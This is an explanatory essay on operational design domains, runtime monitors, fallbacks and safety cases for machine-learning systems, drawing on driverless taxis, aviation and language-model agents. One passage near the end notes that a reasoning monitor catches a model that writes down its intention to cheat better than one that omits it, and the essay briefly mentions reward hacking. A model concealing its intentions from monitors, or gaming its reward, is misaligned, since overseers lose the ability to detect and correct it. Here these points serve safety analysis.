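# Setting and enforcing the conditions under which AI systems with learned components may operate

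## Learned components and why their use is restricted

Engineers who put machine learning into a car, an aircraft or a medical device usually limit where, when and for what it may run. They state the conditions for which they have evidence of safe behaviour, build in a way to detect when those conditions no longer hold, and apply for permission to operate on those terms. The practice is older than machine learning, and ordinary software also needs it, but software that learned its behaviour from data needs it more because of how it is developed.

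A learned component is a part of a system that gets its behaviour from training on examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. For example, to build a program that finds pedestrians in camera images, designers choose a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. They collect images in which people have drawn a box around every pedestrian, and they choose a loss function, which measures how far the network's answers are from those boxes. An algorithm then repeatedly adjusts the numbers to reduce the loss.

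The designers decide how the network learns, but they don't specify what it learns, and nobody can tell what a network of this size has learned by reading its numbers. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, describes a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. The training may have worked as intended. If most of the bears in the images stood in snow, relying on snow reduced the loss.

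### The missing specification

Conventional safety engineering relies on a written specification, which a learned component lacks. In the usual process, the V-model, engineers write down what the system must do, refine this into requirements for each part, and build the parts. They then check each stage, from the individual parts up to the whole system, against the requirements written for it. This lets them trace a piece of code to a requirement, and the requirement to the danger it guards against.

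Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, went through the software part of ISO 26262, the main standard for malfunctions in road-vehicle electronics and software, to find where machine learning breaks this chain. What, they ask, is the specification for recognising a pedestrian? People do it without effort and cannot give necessary and sufficient conditions for it. (Does someone pushing a bicycle count? A child in a cardboard box?)

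The National Academies roughly treat the labelled images as the specification, and add that it will always be incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. Salay and Czarnecki deny that a training set is an adequate substitute for a specification. They disagree mostly about the word "specification", since both sides agree on what is missing. A written rule such as "brake if an object lies within the stopping distance" covers an unlimited number of situations, while ten thousand images cover only ten thousand. For everything in between, engineers have to assume that the component behaves smoothly, so that an input between two training examples gets an answer between theirs. That assumption can fail badly. AlexNet, a well-known image classifier from 2012, labelled a school bus an ostrich after a small, deliberately chosen change to the photograph that was invisible to the human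 eye.

Salay and Czarnecki also calculated what share of the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262 stays usable when a component lacks a specification or a readable implementation. They gave a "highly recommended" method twice the weight of a "recommended" one. Without a specification, about half of the verification methods and about half of the testing methods become unusable, even when engineers can read and understand the implementation. With a specification but an unreadable implementation, three quarters of the verification methods become unusable, but nearly all of the testing methods remain usable. A deep neural network lacks both a specification and a readable implementation, a combination they did not score.

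The claim that learned components have no complete specification can be overstated. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) points out that a top-level requirement such as "identify pedestrians" can be complete and traceable to a danger. Engineers can also specify the training data carefully, or restrict the component to choosing among behaviours already known to be safe. These measures help, but they do not specify which arrangements of pixels count as a pedestrian, and a reviewer would want to check the network at that intermediate level. Specification remains an open problem, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) lists it as the first challenge for the field, because safety requirements for such systems are scattered across regulations, engineering documents, incident reports and people's unstated expectations.

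### How far test results reach

Without a rule to check against, engineers depend heavily on testing, and a test result describes performance on inputs like those in the test. If a detector misses 2 percent of the pedestrians in a large set of daytime images, engineers can estimate its miss rate on similar images, but they can infer almost nothing about its miss rate at night from that result alone. Researchers call a mismatch between the training data and the inputs a system receives in use a distribution shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses the common example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night.

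Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, measured how much performance can drop in conditions absent from the training data. They trained five object detectors of different designs on about 12,400 street images, all from clear days, and then ran them unchanged on images of fog, rain, snow and night. They scored the detectors by mean average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more of the objects present and reports fewer that are absent. Compared with clear days, the detectors lost at most 3 percent of their score in fog, 16 to 24 percent in snow, 19 to 35 percent in rain and 50 to 63 percent at night.

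The bad-weather images came from a different dataset than the clear ones, so some of the loss may be due to differences in cameras and streets. The near-zero loss in fog suggests that these differences did not matter much, unless the foggy scenes were easier. The breakdown by object calls for more caution because the night set contained only 22 trucks. At night, one of the better detectors lost 22 percent of its score on cars, 35 percent on people and 91 percent on trucks.

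A second experiment gives a different ranking. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) tested networks that steer a simulated car directly from camera images, changing one feature of the surroundings at a time. Going from day to night lowered the success rate by about 31 percent on average, as did going from countryside to city. Moderate rain lowered it by only 7 percent. Keeping a car in its lane is a different task from finding every pedestrian, so it is unsurprising that rain affects it less. But this means there can be no general list of conditions in which learned components work, because the conditions depend on the component and its task.

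The losses from individual changes also did not add up when changes were combined. Night and city together reduced performance by 29 percent, slightly less than either alone, while changing from spring to summer and from day to night together reduced it by 81 percent. Testing a system at night and in summer separately therefore does not show how it will perform on summer nights. The training method also mattered. Networks that took their visual features from large pretrained models still succeeded in 85 to 90 percent of runs after three simultaneous changes, while those without such features succeeded in fewer than 50 percent. The drives were simulated and the categories were coarse (rain or no rain, day or night), so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The finding that losses do not add up is more useful because it affects how systems should be tested.

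A learned component can be unreliable even under the conditions in which it was tested. The National Academies note that an error rate of 5 percent is considered excellent on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, while standards for critical subsystems require failure rates below one in a billion. The comparison is loose, since misreading one image does not necessarily cause the vehicle to fail. Still, no plausible amount of extra training data would close a gap that large, so something other than the component has to make up the difference.

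### Hazard, risk and the safety case

Safety engineers distinguish between a component and a system. A component is one part, such as the pedestrian detector. The system is everything that acts together in the world. In a car, that means the cameras, the detector, the planning software, the brakes and any person who supervises them. Safety is a property of the whole system, so the same detector is harmless in a program that sorts holiday photographs.

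A hazard is an event or state of the system that can lead to harm; Salay and Czarnecki give the example of following another vehicle too closely. Under ISO 26262, only malfunctions, such as a broken sensor, count as sources of hazards. This fits learned components poorly, because a detector that misses a pedestrian in the dark may be working exactly as built. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such cases, where nothing has broken but the situation exceeds what the system can do.

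Risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is. A car that hits a cyclist once in ten years may well pose a larger risk than one that scrapes a kerb every week. Engineers call a system safe when its risk is below what society tolerates in the system's setting. The National Academies therefore insist that safety is never absolute and that engineers cannot set the tolerable level on their own.

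A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. For example, part of a safety case might claim that a car gives way to pedestrians at crossings in a particular city after dark, and support this with night-time trials and an analysis of the crossings with poor street lighting. Salay and Czarnecki, describing practice under ISO 26262, say the argument is largely that the developers followed each step of the process with enough rigour. This provides less assurance for a learned component, because careful development does not reveal what the network has learned. The argument then depends more on measured behaviour, and therefore on how the environment is specified.

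These practices came to AI from older fields. Aviation authorities have long approved software by tracing it to written requirements, under the standard DO-178C and its predecessors. Medicine supplied the idea of intended use, under which a manufacturer states what a device is for and is responsible for it within that use. Learned software clearly needs such limits. The National Academies mention imaging systems that do worse when they move from the university hospital that supplied their training data to one with many rural patients or military veterans. Automated driving added the term operational design domain (ODD) for the conditions under which a system is designed to function. The transfer to AI is recent and incomplete, and some safety standards still forbid certain uses of machine learning. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, dates its current AI roadmap to May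 2023 and its first proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI to November 2025. It asks for evidence that a system performs safely within its declared operational domain, and it holds that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it.

### A driverless taxi and its five layers

Suppose a company wants to run driverless taxis in one city, by day and by night, but not in heavy rain. Five successive layers of protection stand between its learned software and a pedestrian on a wet street: the model, its stated conditions, the monitor, the fallback, and authorisation with oversight. The order of the middle layers follows *Defining the operating environment*, guidance by Hawkins at the University of York. It asks developers to define the conditions, show that the vehicle operates safely within them, detect when they no longer hold, and then bring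 the vehicle to a safe state.

The company starts with the model. Its engineers list the hazards, such as failing to brake for someone who steps off the kerb, and decide how accurate the pedestrian detector must be in each kind of scene. They train it on footage from the city's streets, half of it shot after dark. A separate team collects the test data, so that the training and test data are less likely to have the same blind spots.

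The tests go well except in heavy rain, where the detector misses too many people. Wet roads also lengthen the stopping distance. Hawkins treats limits of perception and limits of driving as two separate reasons to restrict a vehicle, and both apply in heavy rain. The engineers could later gather more rain footage and retrain the detector, but for now the stated conditions allow the vehicle to operate in this city at any hour, except in heavy rain. The choice to allow night and exclude heavy rain is specific to this system. In the experiment by Mahin and colleagues, night impaired detection far more than rain did, and a company that had trained only on daytime footage would have had to exclude night. The conditions also need to define "heavy" with a number before anyone can enforce the restriction.

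A runtime monitor checks during operation whether the permitted conditions still hold. In an automated taxi with a limit on rainfall, for example, the monitor compares readings from a rain sensor and a camera with that limit. It may miss a downpour and let the car drive on, or mistake spray from a passing lorry for a downpour and strand the passenger needlessly. The National Academies warn that a monitor which itself relies on machine learning introduces its own errors into the mechanism meant to catch those of other components. They suggest that engineers tune the monitor to catch essentially all departures from the permitted conditions, and then check whether the false alarm rate is acceptable.

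In this case the monitor works and the fallback begins. A car with a driver could hand back control, but the taxi has no driver, so it slows down, leaves the traffic lane and parks, and the company sends someone to fetch the passenger. Being parked is the minimal risk condition, the stable state that the fallback is meant to reach. This state is low-risk only if the car stops in a suitable place, such as a side street rather than a tram crossing.

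The last layer is the city's transport regulator, which read the company's safety case before the first ride and granted a permit with the rain restriction attached. It continues to receive incident reports, and it can narrow the permit or widen it, for example if a retrained detector passes its tests in the rain. Initial approval would not be enough, because some of the safety case's assumptions cannot be tested before deployment. The National Academies single out the assumption that the training data vary in all the ways that unfamiliar situations will later differ from familiar ones. Suppose a new kind of delivery robot appears on the pavements one dry afternoon. Every stated condition holds and the rain monitor detects no rain, but the detector was never trained on such a robot. Somebody has to notice, collect images and have the detector retrained.

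A language-model agent with access to tools is a natural contrast to the taxi. A language model is a learned component that produces text, and it becomes an agent when software turns its output into actions, such as searching the web, sending email or running code. Suppose an office gives an agent access to a mailbox and a company card to arrange staff travel. Some restrictions carry over easily, such as limiting the agent to that mailbox and capping each payment. These limit what the agent can do but don't describe the messages it will have to handle, and no instrument like a rain sensor measures whether an email resembles the ones in the tests. The National Academies say more generally that models such as GPT have a much broader scope than earlier systems, and that their range of environments is harder to characterise for safety purposes. The agent also has no obvious safe state to stop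 in, as the taxi does when it parks. If it stops halfway through changing a booking, the traveller may end up with two tickets or none.

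## The operational design domain and related notions

The taxi company's rule (this city, at any hour, except in heavy rain) is a rough operational design domain (ODD). The term comes from J3016, a standard published by the engineering association SAE International and best known for sorting driving automation into six levels, from none at Level 0 to full automation at Level 5. J3016 defines the ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or a feature of one, "is specifically designed to function" (SAE International, 2021). These conditions can include "environmental, geographical, and time-of-day restrictions", as well as the required presence or absence of certain traffic or road characteristics. One example in the standard is a driverless vehicle for a military base that operates only in daylight and at no more than 25 miles per hour.

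### A design intention

The manufacturer determines a car's ODD, which records the conditions the car is designed to drive in. An ODD that includes snow shows that the car is meant to drive in snow, but doesn't show how well it does so. SAE International states that J3016 imposes no requirements and implies no judgement about how a system performs.

A car can be dangerous inside its ODD and safe outside it. Mahin and colleagues tested detectors that lost at least half their score at night. Under the definition, a company could still build a night-time taxi around one of these detectors and include night in its ODD. SAE International notes that manufacturers may also set the limits for business reasons, such as expected revenue. If the taxi company excludes a suburb because too few people there would pay for rides, a taxi that enters the suburb is outside its ODD but may drive as well as it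 does inside it.

ASAM, an organisation that writes standards for vehicle simulation and testing, describes the ODD differently, as the environment in which a vehicle "can drive safely". This makes a poor definition because engineers need the ODD early, to choose training data and tests, before anyone knows where the car will be safe. It would also mean that a car could never be unsafe within its ODD, since any conditions it couldn't handle would be outside the ODD by definition. Under SAE International's wording, by contrast, "this car is safe in its ODD" is a claim that may be false and needs evidence. Similarly, under the University of York guidance, developers who can't show that the vehicle is safe in the conditions they defined may have to add restrictions.

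Other versions of the definition differ mainly in where the examples go. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, moves the list of restrictions into a note. Each feature has exactly one ODD, however many variables define it, and all of those variables have to be within their limits at once. A car with a motorway feature and a parking feature therefore has two ODDs, and the motorway feature's single ODD covers both weather and roads. At Level 5 the ODD has no design limits, although even a Level 5 car would pull over and wait in a white-out or a flood, as a sensible human driver would.

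J3016 is due for revision, but the 2021 text is still current. SAE International first issued the standard in January 2014, using the vaguer term "driving mode" instead of ODD, and last revised it in April 2021. ISO published a technically equivalent standard, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the same year. DIN, the German standards body, dates the start of a joint revision to August 2023, and a British catalogue lists ISO's 2021 text as current and under review. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) still treat the 2021 edition as the prevailing one and urge an update. One criticism they collect is that the standard includes too little about the environments, infrastructure and contexts in which people will use automated vehicles.

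### The place, the events and the rules for users

The target operational domain consists of the conditions that actually occur where a company wants to use its system, whether or not anyone designed the system for them. For the taxi, these include heavy rain, marathon days and occasional house fires. The company chooses which conditions to include in its ODD, but it can't choose which ones occur in the city. By comparing the two domains, it learns how often the taxis will have to stay parked and which other conditions it would have to design for to keep them running more often.

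Sometimes an operator can change the environment instead. SAE International points out that driverless airport shuttles have existed for decades, on fixed courses with physical barriers that keep everyone else out. The shuttles need only a simple ODD because their environment was built to be simple. A city taxi company can't change the streets this way, so it has to deal with whatever they contain.

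A scenario is a course of events that unfolds under given conditions, for example a child running out between two parked vans on a dry evening. The ODD permits driving on residential streets on dry evenings, but it doesn't list events such as the child running out. The scenarios a vehicle encounters depend on the streets it drives on, and the ODD determines which of them its makers have to design and test for. ASAM is therefore slightly inaccurate in holding that the scenarios a vehicle may encounter depend on its ODD. Even a one-page ODD allows an unlimited number of scenarios, so a car that passes a thousand of them has been tested on only a sample, and someone still has to show why that sample is a good one.

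A use policy is a set of rules for people. A company that sells access to a language model may forbid customers to write malware with it, even if the model is good at writing malware. The company makes this rule because the model's success would cause harm, whereas engineers usually leave a condition out of an ODD because the system might fail. A use policy is breached only when someone breaks it, but a car can leave its ODD without anyone doing anything wrong, for example when the weather changes. The two can overlap, as when a provider forbids customers to rely on a model for drug doses because the model gets them wrong.

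### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

Product law begins with a system's purpose. The European Union's AI Act defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including its specific context and conditions, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. EU medical-device law has a very similar definition, based on the label, instructions, promotional material and the manufacturer's clinical evaluation. In the United States the term is "intended use", and regulators may infer it from a company's claims and conduct as well as from the label. A company therefore can't limit a product's purpose in the manual while advertising it for broader use.

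An intended purpose usually contains something like an ODD, but it also covers the task, the user and the people affected. For example, an app that helps dermatologists decide which moles to biopsy might have operating conditions of a certain phone camera, good light and adult skin. If a patient uses it at home under those conditions to decide whether to see a doctor, the use is within a purely physical ODD but outside the intended purpose. It is also riskier, because no dermatologist is there to catch a wrong answer.

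The AI Act distinguishes a system's intended purpose from its reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use that goes against that purpose but can be expected from ordinary human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse. If patients will predictably get hold of the dermatologists' app, the provider can't dismiss the risk by pointing to the instructions.

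The ODD has no such counterpart. At Level 3 the car drives itself but relies on a person, the "fallback-ready user", to take over on request. SAE International states that a user who has improperly fallen asleep in the driver's seat is still the fallback-ready user. That makes sense in a classification, where the label describes the role for which the manufacturer designed the feature, but a sleeping user will not take the wheel. SAE International mentions monitoring the user as a likely countermeasure to misuse, but the ODD describes operating conditions and doesn't require anyone to predict what users will do.

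There is good reason to predict it. Kim and colleagues cite a survey in which 92 percent of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, at a time when no Level 3 car was on the European market. (The AI Act leaves most requirements for vehicles and aircraft to those sectors' own laws, so a car maker wouldn't normally face its misuse rule directly.)

### Two levels in aviation

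In J3016, the ODD applies to a whole driving feature, including its sensors, planning software and any learned components. EASA uses the term for only part of a system, as Werner (2025) explains in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations*, a master's thesis supervised at the German Aerospace Center. Developers define an operational domain for the whole system and a separate ODD for each "AI/ML constituent", the part that contains the trained model. The constituent's ODD specifies the conditions under which that part must work as expected. Developers also use it when selecting, collecting and preparing the training data.

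Werner applied the scheme to PYCASX, an open-source system that warns pilots of possible collisions, in which machine learning was to reduce the memory required. He wrote one operational domain for the whole system and an ODD for each of two subsystems, one that gives vertical advice and one that gives horizontal advice. He derived each ODD by checking whether each condition in the operational domain mattered to that subsystem's job.

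At the lower level, an ODD may look nothing like a description of weather or geography. Werner compares his result with an earlier ODD for a system of the same family. That earlier ODD consists of six quantities: the time until the aircraft come too close, the distance and angle to the other aircraft, that aircraft's relative heading, and the two speeds. Fog could well matter to the crew, but it isn't on the list because the network receives only these six numbers. Fog could only affect the network by disturbing the sensors that supply them.

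The system's domain can also be wider or narrower than a component's. Suppose the taxi gets a radar that finds pedestrians in heavy rain. The company might then allow the taxi to drive in such rain, even though the camera-based detector's own ODD still excludes it, provided that the taxi stops relying on the detector when the rain sets in. The component's domain is the wider one when developers train a network on closing speeds that its aircraft can never reach, so that the network behaves sensibly near the real limit.

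An aircraft can be within its operational domain while its network is outside its ODD, for example when a faulty sensor reports a speed that no aircraft has ever flown. Good test results throughout the network's ODD therefore don't show that the aircraft is safe throughout its operational domain. Someone also has to show that every permitted flight condition gives the network inputs within its ODD, or that another part of the system takes over when it doesn't. EASA asks for definitions of both domains but doesn't prescribe a format or method for writing them. Werner proposes one and reports that, on the single system he tried, it met most of the requirements he considered.

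### How practitioners saw the ODD in 2022

Car makers and their suppliers had trouble with the ODD even at a single level. *Setting AI in context* (Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues, 2022) is based on interviews with 13 people involved in automated driving. Seven worked for two suppliers in Sweden and the United States that sell directly to car makers, and four for three car makers in Sweden, China and Japan. The other two came from a Japanese research company and the Swedish Transport Administration. The researchers chose people in varied roles, from developers to product owners, and interviewed each for about an hour. They then grouped the statements into themes and presented these to a focus group of four interviewees.

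Four problems emerged. The industry had no standard way to describe operating conditions. It was unclear what process a company should use to define an ODD. People left their assumptions about the conditions undocumented, or passed them on without marking them as assumptions. And the developers of individual functions were not involved enough in defining the conditions those functions would face.

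Two interviewees described different processes for writing an ODD. One started from a use case, such as driving on a motorway, explored where and how that use takes place, and derived the ODD from the findings. The other started from a provisional ODD, kept only the use cases that fitted it, and widened it as the team learned what the system could do. The first process will tend to produce an ODD that resembles the target operational domain, since it begins with the places where customers want the product, while the second will keep the ODD closer to what the system can handle. A car maker and a supplier could therefore easily exchange ODDs and interpret them differently.

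All 13 interviewees accepted SAE International's definition, but their agreement means little because the researchers had shown it to them during the interview. Their complaints are more informative. All of them still complained of the lack of a standard format, and a majority wanted a description of a zone beyond the ODD in which the system performs worse but remains safe, which the definition doesn't provide. With 13 interviewees, the study can show that these problems existed in some companies, but not how common they were.

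Standards have since addressed the complaint about format. ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), sets requirements for a hierarchical list of operating conditions and for the form in which developers write an ODD from it, mainly for Levels 3 and 4. But BSI's vocabulary had already referred to a British specification for ODDs in June 2020, so part of the problem in 2022 may have been that companies weren't using what existed. A shared format also doesn't ensure that companies write down their assumptions or include function developers in meetings.

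### When the ODD is silent

The definition doesn't settle whether a system may operate in a condition that its ODD doesn't mention, and SAE International's text supports both answers. Under that text, a feature operates as designed only when all the variables that define its ODD are within their limits. A condition that corresponds to no variable can't break a limit, which suggests that the system may operate in it. But the definition also refers to conditions for which the feature is *specifically* designed. If nobody thought about a condition, nobody designed for it, which suggests that the system isn't allowed to operate there.

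On 20 June 2026, an empty robotaxi belonging to Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, came upon a fire that emergency crews were attending. Heavy smoke hid the scene, and there were no cones around it. According to Zoox's account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), published by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the vehicle drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed under the guidance of a remote employee, and the crews put out cones that blocked two of the three lanes. Nobody was hurt. Zoox found no other such event, but recalled the software on all 105 of its vehicles because the software might fail to detect and respond to heavy smoke. A week before Zoox announced the recall, the top US vehicle-safety official had warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of emergency workers, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls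 self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

In the report, Zoox describes a software defect but never mentions an ODD, so it is unclear whether the company's stated conditions included smoke. Suppose that the street was permitted and the ODD didn't mention smoke. If conditions the ODD doesn't mention are permitted, the taxi was within its domain and drove badly. The company's safety case was then too broad, since it covered driving in smoke without evidence, and the company must either make the car safe in smoke or exclude smoke from the ODD. If unmentioned conditions are forbidden, the taxi had left its domain without detecting that it had. That is also a failure, because SAE International expects Level 3 and Level 4 features to monitor their own limits and prevent operation outside them. In that case, the incident contradicts the claim that the taxi can detect when it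 leaves the ODD, but not the claim that it drives safely inside it.

The danger to the fire crew was the same on both readings. Either repair requires the car to detect smoke, but one would have it drive through the smoke carefully and the other would keep it out. Zoox's remedy had elements of both. In the first version of the recall report, dated 8 July, Zoox described interim measures to keep its vehicles away from active fires. On 15 July it released an update meant to improve how the software detects and responds to heavy smoke.

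A careful engineer might have thought of smoke, but nobody will think of every condition, and neither forbidding nor permitting everything the ODD leaves out will work. Every street has features that no ODD mentions, such as election posters or the colour of the buses, so if all unmentioned conditions are forbidden, every trip is outside the domain. Rejecting conditions that belong to the domain is called false exclusion. If all unmentioned conditions are permitted, the domain includes a street covered in foam from a burst tank, where nobody has evidence of how the taxi performs. Accepting a condition that doesn't belong is called false inclusion.

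A workable ODD probably has to mix restrictive and permissive defaults. For the kinds of condition known to matter, anything the ODD doesn't list should be excluded. If it lists dry and wet asphalt as the only permitted surfaces, for example, it excludes foam even though nobody imagined foam. Other conditions, such as the colour of the buses, can be permitted by default. However, designers can misjudge which conditions matter. The image classifier that judged animals by the snow behind them relied on a feature its designers would have considered irrelevant. The permissive part therefore needs a separate check for inputs that are out of distribution, meaning unlike the training data, since these can occur while every stated condition holds.

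A car can also be in a situation it can't handle while still inside its ODD. SAE International gives the example of a Level 4 vehicle that encounters unannounced roadworks "within its ODD", can't find a way around them, and gets a new path from a remote human.

Conditions that begin mid-journey raise a different problem, because the ODD may name a condition without specifying a duration. SAE International describes a Level 3 motorway feature whose ODD requires clearly visible lane lines. When the lines fade for a short stretch, the feature continues by using a digital map and the vehicle ahead until they reappear. When they later fade for longer, the feature prompts the user to take over. SAE International comments that a transient change does not necessarily count as leaving the ODD, and that the automated driving system determines when a change calls for the fallback.

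On this reading, an ODD with no time limit allows the car to drive briefly without visible lane lines. This is sensible, since a car that requested help at every worn patch of paint would be useless and possibly dangerous. But the software then sets part of the boundary, and an investigator who has only the ODD can't tell whether a car that drove for eight seconds without lane lines was still within it. The manufacturer could fix this by writing a time limit into the ODD. On the stricter reading, the car leaves its domain at the first faded line, so the investigator needs only the ODD to judge the case, but the car is then outside its domain while it waits for the user to respond.

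Under either reading, the vehicle must sometimes drive outside its ODD. ISO states that a vehicle may do so temporarily while it performs the fallback. This is close to the further zone that most of Heyn's interviewees wanted described, where the system performs worse but remains safe. A taxi that parks when heavy rain begins has to reach the side street in that rain, so the company needs evidence about how the taxi drives in heavy rain, at least slowly and for a few minutes, even though its ODD excludes those conditions.

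## Safety work on the model and safety work on its deployment

The taxi company could deal with its detector's weakness in heavy rain by retraining the detector or by keeping the taxis parked in such weather. Retraining is model-side safety work, which changes or tests the learned component. Keeping the taxis parked is deployment-side safety work, which changes where the component runs, who uses it or what safeguards surround it.

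One way to tell model-side work from deployment-side work is to imagine that one side cannot change. If the streets, weather limits, users and safeguards all had to stay as they are, anything the company could still do to reduce the danger would be model-side work, such as selecting different training images or running the training again. If the model had to stay as it is, including all its adjustable numbers, anything the company could still do would be deployment-side work, such as adding a geofence, a boundary on the map that the car's software will not let it cross.

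A language model's refusals can come from its training or from its deployment. A developer can train the model to turn down requests for malware, which changes the model's weights. Or it can put a filter in front of the model to block such requests, which leaves the weights unchanged, though the customer may see the same message. If somebody copies the model and runs it elsewhere, the copy keeps the trained refusals, at least until somebody trains them away. The copy doesn't include the filter or access limits, such as a rule that only vetted security researchers may use the model for hacking tasks.

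Tests change neither the model nor its deployment, so they have to be sorted by what they measure. Running a self-driving taxi's detector on ten thousand stored images tests the model, while trying to drive the taxi across its geofence tests a safeguard. A trial drive through the city tests both, so if it goes badly, someone has to investigate whether the model or the safeguard needs repair.

Some measures involve both the model and its deployment. Engineers use the ODD to restrict the taxi's operation and to choose its training data. An operator's standing instructions to a language model don't change its weights, so they count as deployment measures, but they only work if the developer has trained the model to follow instructions. Monitoring also depends on training. Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI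 risk* (2026) points out that this works better with a model that writes down its intention to cheat than with one that leaves it out. A change in training can therefore weaken a deployment safeguard even if the safeguard itself stays the same.

The freezing test does not depend on who takes a measure or when. A hospital that trains a purchased model further on its own scans is doing model-side work, although it didn't develop the model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) defines "development" to include applying safeguards as well as designing and training a system, and "deployment" as releasing the system to certain users or applying it to real-world tasks. Installing a filter is therefore development under that definition, but deployment-side work under the freezing test. People who disagree about whether safety depends on "deployment" may be using the word for different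 things.

### What passes between the two sides in AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method for building a safety case for a single learned component. The method has six stages and 17 activities, and each stage ends with a written argument based on the evidence gathered during that stage.

| Stage | What the team does | Side | What it passes on |
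|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decides which of the system's safety requirements fall to the component | Links the two | Requirements for the component |
| 2. Requirements | Turns them into requirements for the model and validates these | Model | Requirements the model can be tested against |
| 3. Data | Defines, generates and validates the data | Model | Data that meet stated requirements |
| 4. Learning | Creates the model and tests it | Model | A trained model |
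| 5. Verification | Checks the model against its requirements | Model | Results, including conditions in which it falls short |
| 6. Deployment | Integrates the model into the system and tests the integration | Deployment | Evidence about the component in its place |

In Stage 1 of AMLAS, the team brings knowledge of the deployment into the work on the model. They start from the whole system's hazards, design and environment, and work out what the component must do to control its share of the risk. In one example, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct positions. This requirement would apply to any technology that did the job, so it doesn't refer to neural networks or accuracy scores.

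What a model must achieve depends on the system and setting in which it is used. A team may need less assurance from a network that detects pedestrians if a conventional sensor system also detects them. The requirements for a cancer-screening model depend on whether an independent clinician checks its output. Hawkins and colleagues also mention models that predict which Covid-19 patients in intensive care will die. These models are highly sensitive to admission criteria, which vary between hospitals and with the number of free beds. A hospital could therefore make such a model less reliable by changing whom it admits.

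If verification shows that the detector fails in heavy rain, the team may revisit the data, the training or the requirement. Relaxing the requirement is safe only if something else controls the risk, as the rain restriction does for the taxi. In the component's safety case, the claim that the component meets its requirements "in the defined environment" is then supported by one argument about development and another about deployment.

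AMLAS covers only part of the system. It explicitly assumes that earlier safety work has identified the right requirements for the component, and leaves the proof of this to the system's safety case. A perfect AMLAS case would show that the detector meets the engineers' requirements, but those requirements could still be wrong. The method is also written mainly for offline supervised learning, the kind used to train the pedestrian detector, in which a network can't affect anything outside while it learns.

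### Khlaaf on alignment and safety

AMLAS treats safety as meaningful only within a wider system, and two well-known arguments apply the same idea to language models. The first is about alignment, the attempt to make an AI system's goals and behaviour match human values. Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that alignment is a system requirement researchers have mistaken for safety.

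The argument starts from the engineering definition of a system requirement, which is a statement of what a system must do to satisfy somebody's intent or needs. Human values are among those needs, so alignment, meaning that a system matches those values, is a requirement. Safety means preventing a system from harming its surroundings. A system can meet its requirements exactly and still do harm, so being aligned doesn't make it safe.

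Khlaaf illustrates this with the system requirement that an automated car get into the correct lane before a turn. A car could meet this requirement by cutting in front of a lorry, so engineers add a safety requirement that the car must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user travelling at a legal speed to accelerate, brake or corner at more than two metres per second squared.

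Khlaaf argues that even a system with well-intentioned specifications needs a risk assessment and additional oversight, because complex systems fail in ways nobody has foreseen. This responds to the objection that a car that cuts in front of lorries isn't aligned, since human values include not causing crashes. The argument is convincing as a point about evidence, because a developer who has shown that a model follows its intended values on a set of tests hasn't yet shown that those values and tests cover the hazards of a particular use.

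It doesn't support Khlaaf's further claim that alignment shouldn't even count as a subset of safety. The safety requirement in the lane example is also a statement of what the car must do. Engineers could train the car's planning software to wait for a gap, or leave the planner alone and add a separate check that blocks dangerous lane changes. Either would reduce the risk. The two requirements differ in where they come from, since one derives from the trip and the other from an analysis of what could go wrong, and this doesn't decide which side should meet them. (Khlaaf's own proposal is to give general-purpose models an ODD, against which developers could assess their hazards.)

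### What the model isn't told

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, are mainly concerned with misuse, and they reason from what a model can know. Their example is phishing, in which a criminal sends emails that lure people to a malicious web page. The argument has four steps:

1. Whether a text does harm often depends on facts outside it. A phishing email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline, with a link. The malicious part is the page behind the link.
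2. The person who requests the email decides what to tell the model, and can leave out the page.
3. Without that information, the model can't distinguish the criminal from an honest marketer.
4. It therefore has to help both or refuse both, and a model that refused to write emails would be of little use to anyone.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, where the attack arrives. Email scanners and lists of malicious addresses stop phishing whether a person or a model wrote the email. The same reasoning applies to disinformation. They cite research finding that true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did. A model that never wrote a falsehood could still supply accurate news summaries to someone who then adds misleading context.

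The essay's title is broader than its argument. Narayanan and Kapoor make exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children, and they want models to refuse to produce it. In a correction, they removed intimate images of adults from these exceptions. A model can't determine whether the person shown has consented, so it can only refuse all such images. Many developers accept that restriction, though they wouldn't accept one that stopped models from writing emails. Narayanan and Kapoor think the argument applies "less strongly" to accidents and to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended.

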